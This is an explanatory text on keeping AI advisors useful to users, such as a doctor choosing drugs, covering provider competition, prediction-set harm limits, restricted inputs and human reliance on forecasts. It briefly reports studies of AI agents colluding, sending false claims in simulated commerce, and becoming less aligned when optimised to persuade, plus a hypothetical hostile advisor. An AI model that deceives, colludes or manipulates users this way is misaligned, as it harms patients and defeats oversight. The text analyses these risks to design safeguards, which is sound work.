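Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of AI utilities comes closer to a person's utility than any single AI's does. They used two sets of 100 AI personas. The first set judged 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, stood in for the human and was told to judge as an ordinary person with common sense. To create the personas, GPT-4.1 rephrased this prompt 100 times, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the same scenarios from 0 to 100 under each version. The second set judged films from the MovieLens dataset, using 100 versions of a prompt about an average viewer's tastes. For these films, the human utility was the average rating from real viewers.

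The researchers fitted the weights on some of the scenarios or films and tested them on the rest. The table shows how much mixtures of all 100 personas reduced mean squared error compared with the best single persona.

| Dataset | Weights of zero or more | Weights that also add up to 1 | Personas used in the first mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | About 52% | About 52% | About 18 |
| MovieLens | About 75% | About 71% | About 26 |

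Weighting the personas equally worked poorly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single persona. Adding personas kept reducing the error, but by less each time. The pattern was similar with more varied personas, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst for the moral scenarios, and fans of different genres for the films.

The film result is stronger evidence than the moral one, because the ETHICS test compares a model with rephrased versions of itself. A third test used people's answers to American opinion polls, taken from the OpinionQA dataset. Each person's utility was 1 for the answer they gave and 0 for the others, and the AI utilities were the probabilities that nine language models assigned to each answer. The best mixture again beat the best single model, on average over 50 people in each of four surveys. Some of that gain may come from hedging, since spreading probability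 over several answers reduces squared error when a person's answer is hard to predict.

All these tests measure average error, but the theorem requires a limit on the error for every action and outcome. A mixture can fit well on average and still be far off for a few treatments.

The researchers also computed equilibria of a simple version of the selection game, in which each AI recommends an action for each situation and the user follows the AI with the best average result. They used two invented tables of utilities with five AIs each, and a film table in which the AIs had the tastes of six groups of real fans. In every case, the user's utility was at least the best possible minus 2ε, where ε was measured only over the outcomes that matter to the proof. It sometimes equalled this lower bound but was usually higher. Adding a second AI significantly improved the user's utility in most cases.

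One of the invented tables shows how the improvement happens. It has three situations, each with a different best action worth 0.92 to the user, and a compromise action worth 0.78 in all three. Every AI gets 0.70 from the compromise. The first AI gets 0.95 from the best action in the first situation but only 0.10 from the best actions in the other two. It therefore recommends the best action in the first situation and the compromise elsewhere, which gives the user an average of 0.83 if the situations are equally likely. The second AI has a similar interest in the second situation. It can win the user over only by offering more, so it recommends the best action in the first two situations, and the user's average rises to 0.87. The third AI has a similar interest in the third situation, so it recommends the best action in all three, and the user's average rises to 0.92.

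### Biases that all the advisors share

Competition doesn't correct a bias that every company shares. Suppose two companies both profit from drug A, and each has the original example's bias of 0.2 against the standard drug. Both models pool the patients at 50% and 70%, as before. Every patient either company would want to put on drug A then receives it, so neither has a reason to change its model. The doctor gets 67 units instead of 69, the same as with one biased advisor, and adding more advisors with this bias wouldn't help.

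With the best constant, the doctor's utility is 0.1 from the hull, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.2 per patient, though the actual loss is 0.02. Cheap generic drugs are a plausible real case, since few companies have much to gain from promoting them. The hospital could fix this by adding an advisor with the opposite bias, such as a model from an insurer that loses 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes drug A. The average of the two advisors' utilities then differs from the doctor's only by a constant, and every equilibrium gives the doctor 69 units. An advisor with the opposite bias works as well here as a neutral one, and may be easier to find.

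If the biases come from imprecise training instead of sales, the condition depends on whether the developers' errors are independent. Collina and colleagues consider developers who all aim for the user's utility and miss at random, so that the errors average out to zero. With |A| actions and |Y| outcomes, the simple average of k models is within ε of the user's utility with probability at least 1 − δ if

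k > ln(2|A||Y|/δ) / (2ε²)

For two drugs, two outcomes and δ = 0.05, 254 models are enough for ε = 0.1 and 1,016 for ε = 0.05, even in the worst case. Fewer may be enough in practice, but only a handful of companies train leading models.

Those companies also use much of the same data and many of the same methods, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If every pair of models had errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 models would reduce the typical error by only 29%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The overlap was substantial, and it was greater for more accurate models. These were mistakes about facts, not differences in goals, so they are only indirect evidence about utilities. They suggest that a hospital that picks the most accurate models may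 end up with advisors that are wrong about the same patients.

### Companies that collude or ignore each other

A Nash equilibrium rules out gains from one company acting alone, but companies might act together. The hull condition also gives some protection against this. If the doctor's utility is exactly a weighted average of the companies' utilities, any agreement that lowers the doctor's utility must also hurt at least one company with a positive weight. That company would have to be paid to take part.

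Such payments can benefit both companies if their biases are unequal. Suppose company A's bias is 0.4 and company B's is 0.2, and they agree to steer the 20 patients at 50% towards drug A. Company A gains 0.7 for each of these patients and company B loses 0.5, so company A could pay company B 0.6 and leave both better off. The doctor loses 0.1 per patient. With equal biases, the companies' utilities always add up to twice the doctor's, so they would have no joint gain to share.

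Collusion can happen without an explicit agreement. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulated sellers that learned to exploit the biases of AI systems advising consumers. Substantial harm remained even when consumers overrode half of the recommendations. Sellers that learned did less harm than sellers with fixed strategies, because competition among them reduced their margins. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) raises the concern that reading models' written reasoning may not be enough to tell whether they are colluding.

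*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists ways to make collusion harder, such as giving each agent different information, delaying feedback and hiding identities. But giving advisors different information limits the guarantee for competing advisors, which then covers only the information they share.

Companies may also fail to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues give an example with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, in which two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge's utility is the sum of the other two's, so the hull condition holds after rescaling. But each side chooses its evidence as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the lawyer makes half of the guilty defendants look innocent. The judge averages 5/3 out of a possible 2, and would do just as well with no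 evidence. If the two drug companies ignored each other in the same way, the doctor would end up in the second row of the earlier table, with 60.2 units.

Finding the equilibrium may be too hard even for companies that try. Yachbes and Tardos cite a proof by Hossain and colleagues that working out one sender's best response to the others is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. The simulations found equilibria easily, but only with a few situations and actions.

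Competition can also reward the wrong behaviour. In the theorem, the doctor knows every model's conversation rule, so a company gains nothing by having its model lie in a predictable way. Real users are easier to fool. El (2025) reports in *Moloch's Bargain* that optimising language models to win over an audience can systematically make them less aligned. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), language models ran competing businesses, and a classifier judged 12.6% of their 2,583 emails to be misaligned. Most of these emails made false claims about checkable facts, and more capable models were no less likely to send them. The hospital therefore still needs to audit each model's forecasts, because competition gives a company a reason to make its model informative only if the hospital can tell when it is.

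The proof also assumes that the companies stick to the rules they chose, so it no longer applies if a company updates its model after winning the contract. Collina and colleagues suggest that models that change over time may need a different theory, in which nobody commits in advance.

### One model for many doctors

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the result from one user to many users with different utilities, each of whom picks one provider. Only some of the providers now have to satisfy the alignment condition, so an extra provider with strange goals does no harm. The providers may also have different data, in which case the benchmark becomes an aligned advisor that knows only what every provider in the aligned group knows. If companies A and B are both in that group and only A has unpublished trial results, the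 theorem doesn't ensure that the doctor learns them.

If providers can offer each user a different model, every user gets close to the benchmark under a condition much like the original one, applied to each user separately. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, this guarantee can fail completely. In the paper's example, two providers know the right answer and two users don't. A user who isn't confident of an answer can opt out for a small payoff. The first provider gets 1/3 if the first user answers correctly and 2/3 if the second user opts out. The second provider's payoffs are the same with the users' roles swapped. A model that revealed the answer would inform both users, leaving its provider with 1/3 instead of 2/3. Both providers therefore stay silent, and both users opt out. With personalised models, each provider would inform the user it wants to be right, so both users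 would learn the answer.

A stronger condition restores the guarantee for shared models that can reveal everything they know. Each provider in the aligned group must have a utility close to a weighted sum of the users' utilities, and every user must get a positive weight from at least one of these providers. Each user then loses at most 2ε/λ, where λ is the largest weight any of these providers gives that user.

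The researchers measured both conditions on OpinionQA, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Mixtures of models again fitted the groups' answers better than single models did, but some groups remained harder to fit, with errors 5% to 20% above the average for the hardest. Among political groups, the hardest to fit was "very conservative" respondents. Errors were 30% to 40% larger under the stronger condition. With one provider, 1/λ for the worst-served political group was about 7 for the best model and more than 10,000 for the worst. At 7, even an ε of 0.05 allows a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too large for the guarantee to be of much use. Adding one or two more providers reduced the typical 1/λ by orders of magnitude.

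Personalised models are also harder to audit. If a model behaves differently with each doctor, the hospital can't combine the doctors' records to test it, and a single doctor may need years to collect enough cases.

### The cost of consulting many advisors

In the main version of the game, the doctor talks to every model about every patient. With five models and four rounds, the doctor would have to read twenty replies before prescribing a drug for a skin infection. The doctor would also have to combine the replies correctly, even though the models share data and their forecasts are far from independent.

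Selecting one model in advance avoids most of this work. The hospital can run all the models on the same patients and calculate what the doctor's average payoff would have been with each, since the lab culture shows how either drug would have performed. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,100 patients are enough to distinguish, with 95% confidence, a truthful model that gives the doctor an average payoff of 0.69 from a vague one that gives 0.60. Comparing five models takes about 1,300 patients.

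Smaller improvements are much harder to detect. Company B's first counter-offer in the bidding war raised the doctor's utility by only 0.001 per patient, too little for any realistic trial to detect. A company has no reason to make an improvement that the hospital can't see, so the bidding could stop short of full information by about the smallest difference the hospital can measure. A larger trial therefore helps the hospital choose between the models on offer and gives the companies a reason to offer better ones.

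The hospital must also keep at least two suppliers competing after it has chosen one. If company B withdraws because it lost the contract, company A can return to the slanted forecasts that earn the doctor 60.2 units.

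## Setting limits on the harm advice can do

Competition protects the doctor only if some company gains by being informative, and an audit detects a biased model only after enough patients have had bad advice. A hospital can also limit in advance how much damage bad advice can do, whatever the company wants. It can control which answers the advice removes from the doctor's list, how many patients the advisor can affect, or what the doctor sees. These limits would restrict an aligned advisor too, so the hospital needs to know how much benefit it would give up in that case.

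### Lists that protect the doctor's right answers

A *prediction set* is a list of candidate answers built to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The usual method is conformal prediction. For each past patient, software scores the correct answer as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. If 90% of these scores were 0.7 or lower, the list for a new patient includes every answer that scores 0.7 or lower, which means a probability of at least 30%. Poor probabilities make the lists longer, but the lists still contain the correct answer about 90% of the time if new patients resemble past ones.

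Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, have the human propose a list first. Applied to skin infections, the doctor lists the bacteria that might be responsible, and the software uses the AI's probabilities to remove some and add others. The final list has to meet two requirements. *Counterfactual harm* is how often the final list C drops a correct answer y that was on the doctor's list H, and it must be rare:

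P(y not in C | y in H) ≤ ε

*Complementarity* is how often the final list recovers a correct answer that the doctor missed, and it must be common enough:

P(y in C | y not in H) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose the doctor names one bacterium for each of 1,000 patients and is right for 800. For each patient, the AI considers only the doctor's choice and one alternative, and its probabilities are accurate.

| Patients | AI's probability for the doctor's choice | Doctor's choice correct | Alternative correct |
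|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 95% | 760 | 40 |
| 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 |

If the final list contains only the bacterium the AI ranks as more likely, it drops 40 of the doctor's 800 right answers, so counterfactual harm is 5%. It recovers 160 of the 200 the doctor missed, so complementarity is 80%. The list is right for 920 patients, up from 800.

Meeting both requirements doesn't always improve on the doctor's own accuracy. A doctor who is right about 980 of the 1,000 patients could lose 49 correct answers under a 5% limit on harm, but has only 20 mistakes to recover. This doctor would need a limit of about 2% or lower. The hospital should find out how often its doctors are right before it sets ε.

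### Finding the two thresholds

Noorani and colleagues prove that the shortest lists meeting both requirements use two thresholds. A bacterium with probability p stays on the list, or joins it, under these rules:

- If the doctor listed it, the software keeps it when 1 − p ≤ k.
- If the doctor didn't list it, the software adds it when 1 − p ≤ m.

The theorem uses the true probabilities, but the software uses the AI's and sets k and m from past cases. To allow 6% harm, it takes the 800 cases in which the doctor was right, ranks the scores of the correct answers and sets k to the 753rd lowest. If a new patient resembles the past ones, the score of that patient's correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 801 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 94% chance of being among the lowest 753. The software sets m in the same way from the 200 cases that the doctor missed. To recover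 at least 75% of such cases, it sets m to the 151st lowest score.

In the example, k is 0.05 and m is 0.20. The software keeps the doctor's choice for the 800 patients in the first row and switches to the alternative for the other 200. A loyal advisor free to name its own best answer would produce the same lists, so a 6% limit doesn't make the decisions any worse here.

A stricter limit can make the software less helpful. If the hospital allows only 1% harm, k rises to 0.80, and the software keeps the doctor's choice on the list for all 1,000 patients. The 200 patients in the second row now have two bacteria on their lists, even though one of the two has an 80% chance of being the right answer. The lists contain the right answer for 960 patients, but the doctor still has to choose from them. A doctor who sticks to their own choice for those 200 patients will be right for 40 of them, compared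 with 160 for a doctor who follows the AI.

A model with meaningless probabilities would also meet both limits, because the thresholds would rise until the lists were long enough. In the extreme case, the list contains every bacterium, which leaves out no right answers but gives the doctor no information. A company can therefore still withhold information by making its model vague.

Noorani and colleagues tested the method on synthetic patient records, using the top one or two diagnoses from a rule-based system in place of the doctor's list. The table shows each list's average length and how often it contained the right diagnosis.

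| Doctor's list | AI model | Doctor alone | Combined list | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top diagnosis | GPT-4o | 71%, length 1 | 90%, length 2.84 | 88%, length 4.64 |
| Top diagnosis | GPT-5 | 71%, length 1 | 91%, length 1.59 | 91%, length 1.76 |
| Top two | GPT-4o | 87%, length 1.95 | 93%, length 3.14 | 90%, length 9.12 |
| Top two | GPT-5 | 87%, length 1.95 | 93%, length 1.65 | 93%, length 1.95 |

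Even with harm limited to 1% or 2%, the combined lists were shorter than the AI's own in every row, because the doctor's list added useful information. With GPT-5 and a two-diagnosis list, the combined list was also shorter than the doctor's. With the weaker GPT-4o, the doctor would have had to consider about three diagnoses. The real benefit could be smaller, since the simulated doctor's lists came from the same system that generated the patients.

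One test used answers from real people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. For the hardest images, the two most common human answers included the right one 80% of the time. The combined lists included it 90% of the time and averaged 1.49 answers.

### Adjusting the threshold after every case

The ranking argument fails if new cases differ from past ones, which could happen if the company updates its model or if doctors start writing their lists differently once they know how the AI responds. In a conversation, the cases are bound to differ because the doctor's later lists depend on the AI's earlier replies. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the thresholds after every case.

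In each round, the doctor sends a list and a message, and the AI replies with a revised list and a message. The doctor decides when to stop, and the correct answer becomes known afterwards. The hospital chooses what counts as harm. It could count any round in which the AI's list omits a correct answer that is on the doctor's latest list. A more lenient rule would count the omission only if the doctor had listed the answer for two rounds in a row, and a stricter one would count it if the doctor had ever listed the answer. In the experiments, a complementarity failure was a final round in which neither list contained the correct answer.

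The thresholds stay fixed during a case. Once the lab result is in, the software updates the threshold for the doctor's candidates:

new threshold = old threshold + step × (harm − ε), but never below 0

Here "harm" is 1 if harm occurred in that case and 0 otherwise. With a step of 0.1 and a 5% limit, the threshold rises by 0.095 after a case with harm and falls by 0.005 after a case without it. One harmful case therefore offsets 19 harmless ones, which corresponds to harm in 1 of 20 cases, or 5%. A separate threshold for new candidates follows the same rule, with complementarity failures in place of harm.

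No score is above 1, so once the threshold reaches 1, every candidate that the doctor lists stays on the AI's list. Harm is then impossible until the threshold falls again, which means that the threshold can never exceed 1 + step. Each harmful case pushes it up, so there can't be many more of them than the harmless cases offset. After T cases, starting from a threshold of 0:

share of cases with harm ≤ ε + (1 + step)/(step × T)

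With a step of 0.1, the last term allows 11 extra harmful cases in total, so the limit is 16% after 100 cases and 6.1% after 1,000. The extra cases are likely to come early, when the threshold is near 0 and the lists leave out almost everything. By the same proof, a hospital can reduce the allowance from 11 cases to one by starting the threshold at 1, but the first patients' lists will be long.

The proof uses only this arithmetic, so it assumes nothing about how the model works, what the company wants or how the doctor behaves. It holds even if the model changes overnight. But the hospital must learn the outcome of each case before the next one starts, and its own software, not the supplier's, must build the lists.

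The limit is a percentage of all cases, not just of those in which the doctor had the right answer. If the doctor has the right answer in only 10% of cases, a 5% limit would let the AI drop half of those answers. For complementarity, a 50% limit on failures requires nothing of the AI if the doctor's final list is wrong in only 40% of cases. The online version of the single-round method avoids this by updating each threshold only after the cases it applies to, so each limit holds as a percentage of those cases.

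Two other gaps matter if the company is biased. The limit counts every harm equally, so a model could stay within the 5% limit while concentrating harm on the patients for whom a wrong answer is most profitable. The algorithm also controls only the lists, so the model's written messages could still persuade the doctor to reject a correct answer that remains on the list.

### Tests of the multi-round method

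Noorani and colleagues first simulated conversations about synthetic patients. GPT-4o-mini played the human and received the patient's demographics and a few symptoms, while DeepSeek-Chat played the AI and received other evidence. The rates of harm and complementarity failure settled close to their targets. The simulated human abandoned correct diagnoses more often when the researchers allowed more harm, and corrected more of its mistakes when they required more complementarity.

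They then ran an experiment with 50 participants recruited through Prolific, a site for online studies, covering 1,000 interactions. Participants saw a cluttered image for one second and gave a range of three consecutive numbers for how many shapes of a certain kind it contained. An AI assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a noisy version of the image, replied with its own list of numbers. Participants saw the image again for half a second and revised their range. After the assistant replied once more, they gave a final answer.

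The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three assistants. Assistant A had targets of 5% for harm and 50% for complementarity failures. Assistant B differed only in allowing 30% harm, and assistant C only in allowing 70% complementarity failures.

| Situation | AI's list included the right number | AI's list omitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Participant started with the right number (assistant A) | 5.1% abandoned it | 35.3% abandoned it |
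| Participant started without it (assistant B) | 35.8% found it | 6.4% found it |

The percentages in the table don't prove that the lists caused the whole difference. The assistant may have made more errors on harder images, where people are probably more likely to change their minds anyway. The comparison between assistants is stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned to them. As predicted, participants abandoned right answers more often with assistant B than with A, and corrected fewer mistakes with C than with A. But each assistant had only about 17 participants, and none was trying to mislead them.

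The lower row also shows how much benefit can be lost after the AI gives useful advice. Even when the list contained the number they had missed, nearly two-thirds of participants gave a final range that didn't include it.

### Limits for an advisor that may be a friend or an enemy

Both methods need outcomes from earlier cases. A hospital introducing a new model may have none, and checking the model's claims against known averages is not enough. The 2025 version of *Friend or Foe*, by Fudenberg and Liang, gives an example with 100 patients, in which a treatment works for all 40 who have a certain trait and none of the other 60. A hostile AI could report that the treatment works for none of the 40 and for two-thirds of the 60. The reported average is still 40%, so the hospital would believe the report, treat the 60 and help nobody. A record of outcomes would expose the lie, but only after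 doctors had treated the patients.

The 2026 version considers two protections. The hospital can fix the share of patients who get the treatment and let the AI choose only who gets it. It can also restrict the AI's inputs to limit how much they reveal about who will benefit. Fudenberg and Liang compare the best case, in which the AI is perfectly aligned and the inputs are as useful as possible, with the worst case, in which the AI's objective is to do as much harm as possible and the inputs let it do so.

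Suppose the treatment would help 40 of 90 patients. Treating a patient is worth +1 if the treatment works and −1 if it doesn't, and withholding it is worth 0.

| Design | Patients treated | Total if the AI is aligned | Total if the AI is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The AI decides freely | 40 or 50 | +40 | −50 |
| Fixed number, unrestricted inputs | 40 | +40 | −40 |
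| Smaller fixed number, unrestricted inputs | 15 | +15 | −15 |
| Smaller fixed number, restricted inputs | 15 | +15 | −5 |

Fixing the number limits the damage, but with unrestricted inputs, each unit the hospital removes from the worst-case loss also removes a unit from the best-case gain.

Restricting the inputs improves the trade-off. In the last row, the AI can use the inputs to identify patients who are certain to benefit, but not to identify any group in which the treatment works less than a third of the time. An aligned AI can still find 15 patients who will all benefit. The worst a hostile AI can do is choose 15 patients of whom 5 benefit and 10 don't. Compared with the fixed number of 40, this reduces the hospital's largest possible loss from 40 units to 5, but it also reduces the gain from an aligned AI from 40 units to 15.

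The restriction is one-sided because the treatment fails more often than it works. Without the AI, the hospital would give the treatment to no one, so an aligned AI adds value by finding patients who will benefit. Information that singles out patients who won't benefit is mostly useful to a hostile AI. For a treatment that usually works, the hospital should instead let the AI identify clear failures but not clear successes.

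How strict the restriction should be depends on w, the weight the hospital gives to the worst case, with 1 − w for the best case. If the treatment's overall success rate p is below 50%, the lowest success rate that the inputs should be able to reveal is:

1 − √((1 − p)/(2w))

For p = 4/9 and w = 5/8, the formula gives the one-third in the table. If w is below about 0.28, the result is negative and the hospital should not restrict the inputs. If w is 0.9 or higher, the hospital should not use the AI for these patients.

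The hospital should stop using the AI at a lower w for groups whose success rates are far from 50%, because it is already fairly sure how to treat them. In Fudenberg and Liang's example with three age groups, the treatment works for about 44% of patients aged 18–39, 70% of those aged 40–75 and 10% of those over 75. By their formulas, the hospital should stop using the AI once w reaches 0.56 for the oldest group, 0.71 for the middle group and 0.9 for the youngest.

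It may be hard to know how much a set of inputs could reveal to a capable model, and the paper leaves open how to work this out from real data. The 2025 version suggests a simpler protection. Suppose a treatment would help 25% of patients, and the only input is a yes-or-no trait that 1% of patients have. The other 99% can't have a success rate much above 25%, so no claim consistent with the known average would persuade the hospital to treat them. A hostile AI can then cause unnecessary treatment for at most 1% of patients, but an aligned AI can also help at most 1%, even though the treatment would help 25%.

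A drug company wants sales and gains nothing from choosing the wrong patients, so it is not usually hostile in this sense. Fixing the number of prescriptions works much better against this kind of bias. In the skin infection example, suppose the hospital lets the company's model choose patients for the company's drug but fixes the number at 50 out of 100. The company's extra profit is then the same whichever patients the model picks, so the company does best if the model picks the 50 with the highest chances of susceptibility. The doctor earns 69 units, the same as with a loyal advisor.

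The hospital doesn't have to get the number exactly right. Fixing it at 40 or 60 gives 68 units, and any number from 31 to 69 gives more than the 67 units the doctor would get if the biased model chose freely. If the model is loyal, a poor choice of number loses the difference between 69 units and what that number gives. Fudenberg and Liang don't analyse partly aligned advisors, but suggest them as a subject for future work.

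### Choosing what the doctor sees

The prediction-set methods treat the doctor's response to advice as outside their control. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) treat it as something the hospital can predict and take into account. By "impressionable" they mean that people's answers depend on how the advice is presented. A doctor who sees "95% confident" may give a different diagnosis from one who sees a warning about the model's reliability.

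For each patient, the hospital's software makes three choices, which together form one *action*:

1. whether to consult the doctor or use the AI's answer directly
2. what to show the doctor, such as a confidence score or a warning
3. how to combine the doctor's answer with the AI's

The software learns to predict how likely each combination of final answer and correct answer is for each patient and action. This prediction includes the display's effect on the doctor, so nobody has to specify how doctors think.

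The hospital can decide later how much each kind of error matters and how much a doctor's time costs. The software then calculates the expected loss of every action and picks one by quantal response, the randomised rule from the game between competing companies. Here, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(−β × expected loss). Because the model predicts outcomes instead of losses, the hospital can change its priorities by recalculating the expected losses, without retraining the model.

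### When the predictions are good enough

Gao and colleagues require the predictions to satisfy *collaborative outcome indistinguishability*. This condition takes the comparison between simulated and real results that Gopalan and Hu use to explain calibration, and applies it to average losses. The average loss that the model predicts must be within ε of the true average loss, for every loss and cost the hospital might choose. This must hold for every policy on a fixed list of alternatives and for the policy that the software itself would adopt. The predictions don't have to be right for every patient.

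The guarantee follows in three steps. The true loss of the software's policy is at most ε above its predicted loss. Its predicted loss is at most ln|A|/β above that of any alternative, where |A| is the number of actions. And each alternative's predicted loss is at most ε above its true loss. Adding these up gives:

true loss ≤ true loss of the best alternative + 2ε + ln|A|/β

With ten actions, ε = 0.02 and β = 100, the gap is at most about 0.063. If the alternatives include "ask the doctor without showing any advice", patients do at most 0.063 worse on average than with the doctor alone, however biased the AI is. If they also include "follow the AI", the hospital gives up at most the same amount when the AI is loyal.

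An *auditor* checks the condition on records that the model has not seen. It either passes the model or reports a failure by returning a policy, a loss and the direction of the prediction error. Training starts with a model that assigns every outcome equal probability. After each failure, the training algorithm shifts the model's probabilities to reduce the error, and the auditor checks the model again on new records.

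The auditor can estimate the loss of a policy that nobody has used by giving more weight to records in which the action taken matches that policy. This works only if every action had a probability of at least γ > 0 of being taken for every kind of patient. The number of records the auditor needs is proportional to 1/(γ²ε²). If the hospital picked among ten actions at random, γ would be 0.1, and with ε = 0.02 this factor is 250,000, before other factors that depend on the number of policies and outcomes. While the hospital collected these records, about nine in ten patients would not get the best action for them, even if the AI were perfectly aligned.

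### Results, and the risk of manipulation

Gao and colleagues' experiments were much smaller. One used chest X-ray assessments by 159 radiologists, with 259 images for training and 65 for testing. For each image, the software could use a probability from the AI, from an unaided radiologist or from a radiologist who had seen the AI's probability. The baseline always used the one option that worked best overall in training. The score was 1 minus the average error in the probability, minus the cost of consulting a radiologist.

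| Cost of a radiologist | Condition | Radiologist consulted | Score | Score with the best single option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Airspace opacity | 94% | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| 0 | Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 78.5% | 0.768 | 0.743 |
| 0.02 | Airspace opacity | 54% | 0.763 | 0.751 |
| 0.02 | Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 1.5% | 0.767 | 0.723 |
| 0.10 | Both | 0% | 0.697 and 0.768 | 0.697 and 0.768 |

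The same trained model produced all of these policies. As the cost rose, the software first stopped consulting radiologists about the condition for which their input helped least. With only 65 test images, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could be due to chance.

In another experiment, simulated people based on records of real ones judged whether text was sarcastic. With free human input, the method was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the best fixed policy. On a similar task about art, the two did about equally well. These results depend on how accurately the simulation reproduces human responses.

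The guarantee no longer applies if the company changes its model after the hospital has collected the records, or if doctors start to respond differently to the displays. It also does not restrict whose losses the software minimises. Gao and colleagues warn that the framework could be used to manipulate people or increase over-reliance on AI. A drug company that set the losses to match its own interests would learn which display sells the most prescriptions. The hospital therefore has to choose the losses and control the display itself.

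## Whether people use calibrated advice well

The guarantee of zero swap regret applies to a doctor who takes calibrated forecasts at face value. Real people often respond differently. They may give a forecast too little weight, stop looking for evidence of their own, or fail to work out when the advisor knows better.

### People with AI advice against either one alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI. The paper expresses differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

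People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. The second difference varied a lot between kinds of experiment.

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
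| AI more accurate than people | −0.54 |
| People more accurate than AI | +0.46 |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People classifying bird photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have been more accurate if they had always followed the AI.

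Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. This is weak evidence about calibrated forecasts, because calibration was not among the factors they compared.

The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions where participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. When the AI explained its answers, the human–AI combination beat the better of the two working alone by about 0.30 if participants also got feedback, but fell short by 0.31 if they didn't.

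Only 24 results had both features, and plausible values for them range from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment varied only the feedback, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. Still, a doctor who gets a lab culture result for every patient can learn things from that feedback that most of these participants could not.

### Fact-checking with calibrated forecasts

Feedback did not solve the problem in an experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026). In the experiment, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements as true or false. For each statement, they saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o that it was true. They could search the web, earned more for accurate answers and saw the correct answer after every statement.

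Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had always followed the AI. Their own judgment helped in some cases and hurt in others. When the AI's forecast was 50%, they were right in 62% of cases, so they had useful information of their own. But they did worse than if they had followed the AI when its forecast was below 33% or above 69%.

One way to describe this is to estimate how much weight people give each source of evidence. If b is the weight on the AI's forecast and c the weight on the person's own evidence, then:

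log-odds of the final forecast = b × log-odds of the AI's forecast + c × log-odds from the person's own evidence

When the two sources are independent and true and false statements are equally common, the correct weight on each is 1. Suppose the AI forecasts 80% and the person's own evidence points to 30%. The table applies the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated for their participants, and those that Agarwal and other colleagues estimated for professional radiologists in an earlier study.

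| Who combines the evidence | Weight on the AI | Weight on own evidence | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Fact-checking participants | 0.8 | 1.6 | 44% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 41% |

Both groups end up on the wrong side of 50%, but for different reasons. The fact-checkers gave the AI nearly the right weight but overrated their own evidence, whereas the radiologists judged their own evidence about right but largely ignored the AI. Using a more flexible model, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that ideal reasoning would have raised the fact-checkers' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Removing only their overconfidence would have added 1.7 points, and removing only their neglect of the AI, 0.1.

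These estimates assume that all participants combine evidence in the same way. If the estimates are right, amateurs mostly need to learn how often they themselves are wrong, while professionals need a reason to trust the advisor. Agarwal and colleagues offer this contrast as a hypothesis because the two studies also differed in task and method.

The fact-checkers' overconfidence is also a problem for the agreement protocol, which requires calibrated replies from the person. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true.

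Confident forecasts also reduced effort. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's forecast that it was true was 100% than when it was 50%. In a second experiment, which also included cases without individual forecasts, seeing the forecasts reduced the average time from about 48 seconds to 45, and the share of cases in which people reported using outside sources from 69% to 63%. The reduced effort did little damage overall, but people's own evidence became less accurate by an estimated 2.7 points when the AI's forecast was below 25%.

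### Choosing which cases people decide

Agarwal and colleagues used the first experiment to work out a better division of labour between people and the AI. Let V(x) be the share of cases that people get right when they see a calibrated forecast of x. If the AI decides alone, the share it gets right is the larger of x and 1 − x. So the AI should decide whenever that share is higher than V(x), which here means when the forecast is below 33% or above 69%.

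The shape of V also determines how much of the forecast to reveal in the remaining cases, as in Bayesian persuasion but with people's accuracy in place of the advisor's payoff. In the data, V curves upwards, so replacing two different forecasts with their average never raises expected accuracy, and people should therefore see the full forecast.

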